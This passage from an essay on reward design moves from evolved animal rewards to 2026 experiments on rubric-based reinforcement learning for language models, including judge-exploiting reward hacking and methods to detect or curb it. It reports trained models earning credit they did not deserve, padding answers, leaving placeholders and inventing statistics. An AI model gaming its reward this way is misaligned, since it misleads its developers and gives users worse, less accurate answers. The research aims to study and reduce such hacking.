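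We can also ask whether the rewards that evolved in animals were ever complete. Natural selection has no wishes, so the test is whether those rewards rank situations by fitness. Human rewards don't do so today, as the taste for sugar and the use of contraception show, and they probably never did. If the theory of kin detection is right, unrelated children who grew up together would have felt some aversion to marrying each other in any century. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, some populations survived with a liking for poison.

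A complete reward might even have been worse for some animals. In Singh and colleagues' example of a forgetful bird, a reward for eating ranked the bird's possible lives correctly, but the bird caught far more worms when rewarded mainly for novelty. A reward has to both rank results and guide a learner with limited memory, and the best reward for one purpose may be a bad one for the other.

Animals have managed with incomplete rewards partly in the ways the replies recommend. Inner states such as hunger reflect a little of an animal's history, and social learning supplies what the genome doesn't specify. Natural selection also revises the rewards, but it takes many generations and works through animals dying or failing to reproduce when their rewards mislead them. Sugar has been cheap for only a few human generations, too short a time for selection to have changed the taste for it much.

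## Fixed and revised rewards in trained AI systems

Engineers, unlike natural selection, can revise a reward while a model is still training. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether they need to. These experiments concern how to keep a reward useful while a learner tries hard to maximise it, so they are not evidence about which drives people have.

### How a language model gets its reward

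A language model first learns to predict human text, a stage that engineers call pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. No such check exists for a medical explanation or a short story. Developers therefore often have a second model, the judge, mark each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is then

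R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for naming the likely causes, 3 for explaining when to call an ambulance, and 2 for naming a drug and its dose. An answer that does only the first two gets 8/10.

Other developers start from general principles. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* mentions the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, which another model interprets to produce the training signal.

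A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four answers get 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all four get 0.7, the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a judge that gives every answer the same mark can't train the model, even if the mark is fair.

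### What optimisation does to a fixed rubric

A rubric can leave out something that matters, the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers. The judge can also give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers. At regular intervals, three more capable models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without influencing the training. The researchers then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine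 and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

Part of the rise may have occurred without better cheating, because a model that has stopped improving earns few new credits legitimately. The judge's mistakes then make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more frequent than before. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are more convincing. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

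In about a third of the mistakes, a judge gave full credit for part of a requirement, such as naming the drug but not the dose. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

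A stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. Capable models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the answers the model gave before training. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Researchers are trying several ways to detect or reduce reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to detect when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't optimise against one fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

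### Changing the reward during training

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that even a comprehensive reward becomes unreliable if it stays fixed while a model optimises it. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on 944 writing tasks and on 5,000 role-play prompts. Each training run had 120 steps and took about a day.

Every five steps, a separate model called the designer (GPT-5.4) examined recent answers and their scores, looked for a fault in the reward and proposed several repairs. The system then scored the same answers with the old reward and with each repaired version. It adopted a repaired version only if that version corrected the fault without damaging the scores of good answers or the score differences between answers that GRPO needs.

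In the writing experiment, for example, answers that contained word-count tags and unfilled placeholders still scored well. At step 15 the designer added a "guard" score between 0 and 1 for avoiding these, and multiplied the ordinary score by it. A letter with an ordinary score of 0.8 and a guard score of 0.4 would then get 0.32. Adding a criterion instead would have lowered the score much less, since a letter that scored 0.8 on nine criteria and 0 on a tenth would still average 0.72. At step 50 the designer proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but the system rejected it because it made the answers' scores too similar. The guard still gave perfect scores to some letters with blanks in square brackets, so the designer added a rule against them at step 55.

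The table compares the results with those of other reward systems. Quality is the average score out of 100 from three judge models not used in training. The hack rate is the percentage of written answers or role-play turns that contain a listed trick, such as invented statistics.

| Reward | Writing quality | Writing hack rate | Role-play quality | Role-play hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
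| One fixed rubric per type of task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| New rubric for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Final EvoRS reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 5.4 | 60.6 | 7.2 |

The benefit in role-play looks real. EvoRS did better than the fixed per-prompt rubrics in 145 of 194 conversations. It also had the lowest rate of repeated sentences, a measure that needs no judge. The rate was 1.1 per cent for EvoRS, 7.0 per cent for the starting model, and between 10.9 and 23.1 per cent for the four rival methods. In writing, the advantage was very small, with EvoRS doing better than the fixed rubrics on 502 tasks and worse on 463.

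The last row is the main evidence that a reward has to change during training. Li and colleagues took the reward that EvoRS had arrived at and kept it fixed from the first step. Compared with EvoRS, role-play quality was 5.1 points lower and writing quality 0.7 points lower, although the writing hack rate was also slightly lower. This tests only one fixed reward, which the designer had adapted to a model late in training, so it may have suited a model early in training badly. To support the broader claim, Li and colleagues would need to compare EvoRS with fixed rewards designed with equal effort for all of training. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because their margins of error reflect differences between test items, not between training runs.

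### A fixed reward with better feedback

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, got large gains without changing the reward. Their model, Ling-3.0-Flash, learned to write small web applications on request. The rubric for each request, the table of penalties and the judge (Claude Opus 4.8) stayed fixed.

An application gets 0 if its format or code is invalid and 0.1 if it is valid but would not run. Otherwise its reward is

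R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

where P is the sum of its penalties, capped just below 1. A missing core feature costs 0.35 and a minor display flaw costs 0.02, so an application with both gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.704.

Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 26.85 per cent of the tests in the MiniAppBench benchmark. After training with a reward given only for meeting every requirement, it passed 27.00 per cent. When every attempt at a request failed, all got 0 and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The graded reward raised the pass rate to 33.00 per cent. The judge also identified the code that had probably caused each fault. Giving that code up to three times the usual weight when training on below-average answers raised the pass rate to 41.25 per cent. This version also gave slightly more weight to the rest of the code in better answers.

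The model's score also rose from 71.71 to 76.19 on a second benchmark with different tasks and marking, so the improvement was not specific to the judge used in training. A fixed reward can therefore stay useful for a whole training run, at least for web applications, whose requirements are easier to list than those of a good role-play. But Jin and colleagues did not compare the fixed reward with a revised one or measure how often the model exploited the judge, which read the code without running it. Results for one kind of application, tools, fell from 31.58 to 24.14 per cent.

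### Letting the objectives evolve

In both experiments, people chose the task. The system in *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) instead generates its own objectives. It maintains a population of short reward programs, each with a simple controller trained to maximise it, and tests every controller on every reward. It keeps a reward only if that reward's own controller scores higher on it than all the others and does better than random behaviour. A planner language model then analyses the results and suggests new objectives, and a second language model writes them as code.

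These rewards have to pass a test the researchers wrote, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals passed on their rewards by surviving and breeding. In a card game with no built-in goal, the system first rewarded putting cards in ascending order and later rewarded patterns involving equal spacing or prime numbers. For a simulated running body, it produced a reward for galloping backwards.

The final populations averaged 0.38 on a diversity measure that is 0 when all controllers do equally well on the same rewards. They averaged 0.22 without the planner and 0.16 when the rewards were written independently of one another. The evolved controllers were also useful for ten card tasks that the researchers had chosen beforehand. After 10,000 rounds of practice, a program that switched between 15 of them won about 62 per cent of comparisons with controllers trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds.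 This comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the 15 controllers.

Only the reward programs evolved, while the environments, the training method, the survival rule and the instructions to the language models stayed fixed. The instructions asked for a "SIMPLE and interesting objective", and the survival rule favours objectives that are learnable and different from the rest, whether or not anyone wants them. The choice of language model also made a large difference. In the card game, diversity reached 0.80 with the most capable of three models, 62 per cent higher than with the next best. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that experiments in such limited worlds can't demonstrate unbounded evolution.

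### Who judges the revisions

EvoRS similarly kept its judge model, designer model, permitted types of edit and standard for accepting revisions fixed. For instance, it rejected a candidate if any of six measures of reliability fell by 0.05 or more. Li and colleagues chose those measures and thresholds, and they could have chosen badly. Revising a reward therefore moves the problem of specification to the standard used to judge revisions. If that standard can change too, something else has to determine whether the changes are improvements.

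Moving the problem can still make it easier, because comparing two rewards on 48 answers that a model has written, as EvoRS did in one round, is simpler than foreseeing every answer it might write. The model is also not trained directly to pass the acceptance test. But it may face some indirect pressure to do so, because the system can select the best-looking of several candidates up to 24 times in a run, and some may look good only because the test is flawed.

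The judges that evaluate the finished models are usually models themselves. *Rubric Dropout* cautions that its own stronger judge "is not ground truth". In the EvoRS experiments, the three final judges disagreed about how much the training had improved the model's writing. GPT-5.6-Terra scored it 0.2 points higher than the starting model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it 3.2 points higher. The judges also disagreed about whether the model trained with one fixed rubric had improved at all.

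People checked only small samples of the models' judgements. When three models ranked answers for a separate test of the rewards, they agreed with one another on 84 per cent of pairs. People agreed with the models' combined ranking on 71 per cent of pairs from 20 groups of answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models may therefore share preferences that people don't have. People and models agreed more often about whether an answer contained one of the listed tricks, with 88 to 90 per cent agreement across 60 answers.

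The researchers drew up that list from the starting model's answers and did not let the auditing model add to it. This made the comparison between methods fair, but any new kind of trick that a model learned during training would not have counted.

### What pretraining supplies

These rewards can be short because the judge model has already learned a great deal in training. For example, one of the writing criteria in EvoRS is "reader effect". Nobody could write a conventional program to measure that, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can at least attempt it.

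Pretraining also shapes the model being trained. The reader who mentioned Anthropic's constitution argues that pretraining gives a language model a range of potential behaviours, and that reinforcement learning selects among them. On this view, a reward only has to favour the right behaviours among those the model has already learned from people, and doesn't have to describe everything people care about.

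The web application experiment partly supports this view. Ling-3.0-Flash passed 9.05 per cent of the tests at first and 26.85 per cent after training on other models' examples. Reinforcement learning then added 14.4 points, somewhat less than the examples had. So the reward contributed a good deal to making the applications work, though the model did not need it to learn what a web application is.

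However, training can also make a model worse at things it could already do. All four rival rewards in the EvoRS experiments left the model worse at role-play than it was before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' model became less accurate, though it had already learned to follow instructions before they trained it, so its earlier accuracy can't be attributed to pretraining alone. In both cases, optimisation weakened good qualities that the reward didn't protect.

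Developers can penalize a model for moving too far from its starting version, which is a crude way to preserve behavior that the reward doesn't cover. Li and colleagues used a very small penalty in all their training runs, and it did not prevent the decline in role-play. A larger penalty might have, but it would also have limited what the model could learn from the reward.

Byrnes expects the first artificial general intelligence to learn mainly by reinforcement rather than from human text. Such an agent would start with few human habits for a reward to select from or preserve, so its reward would have to specify much more. The reader who defends pretraining thinks future language models will share some of these difficulties, because reinforcement learning is a growing part of their training.
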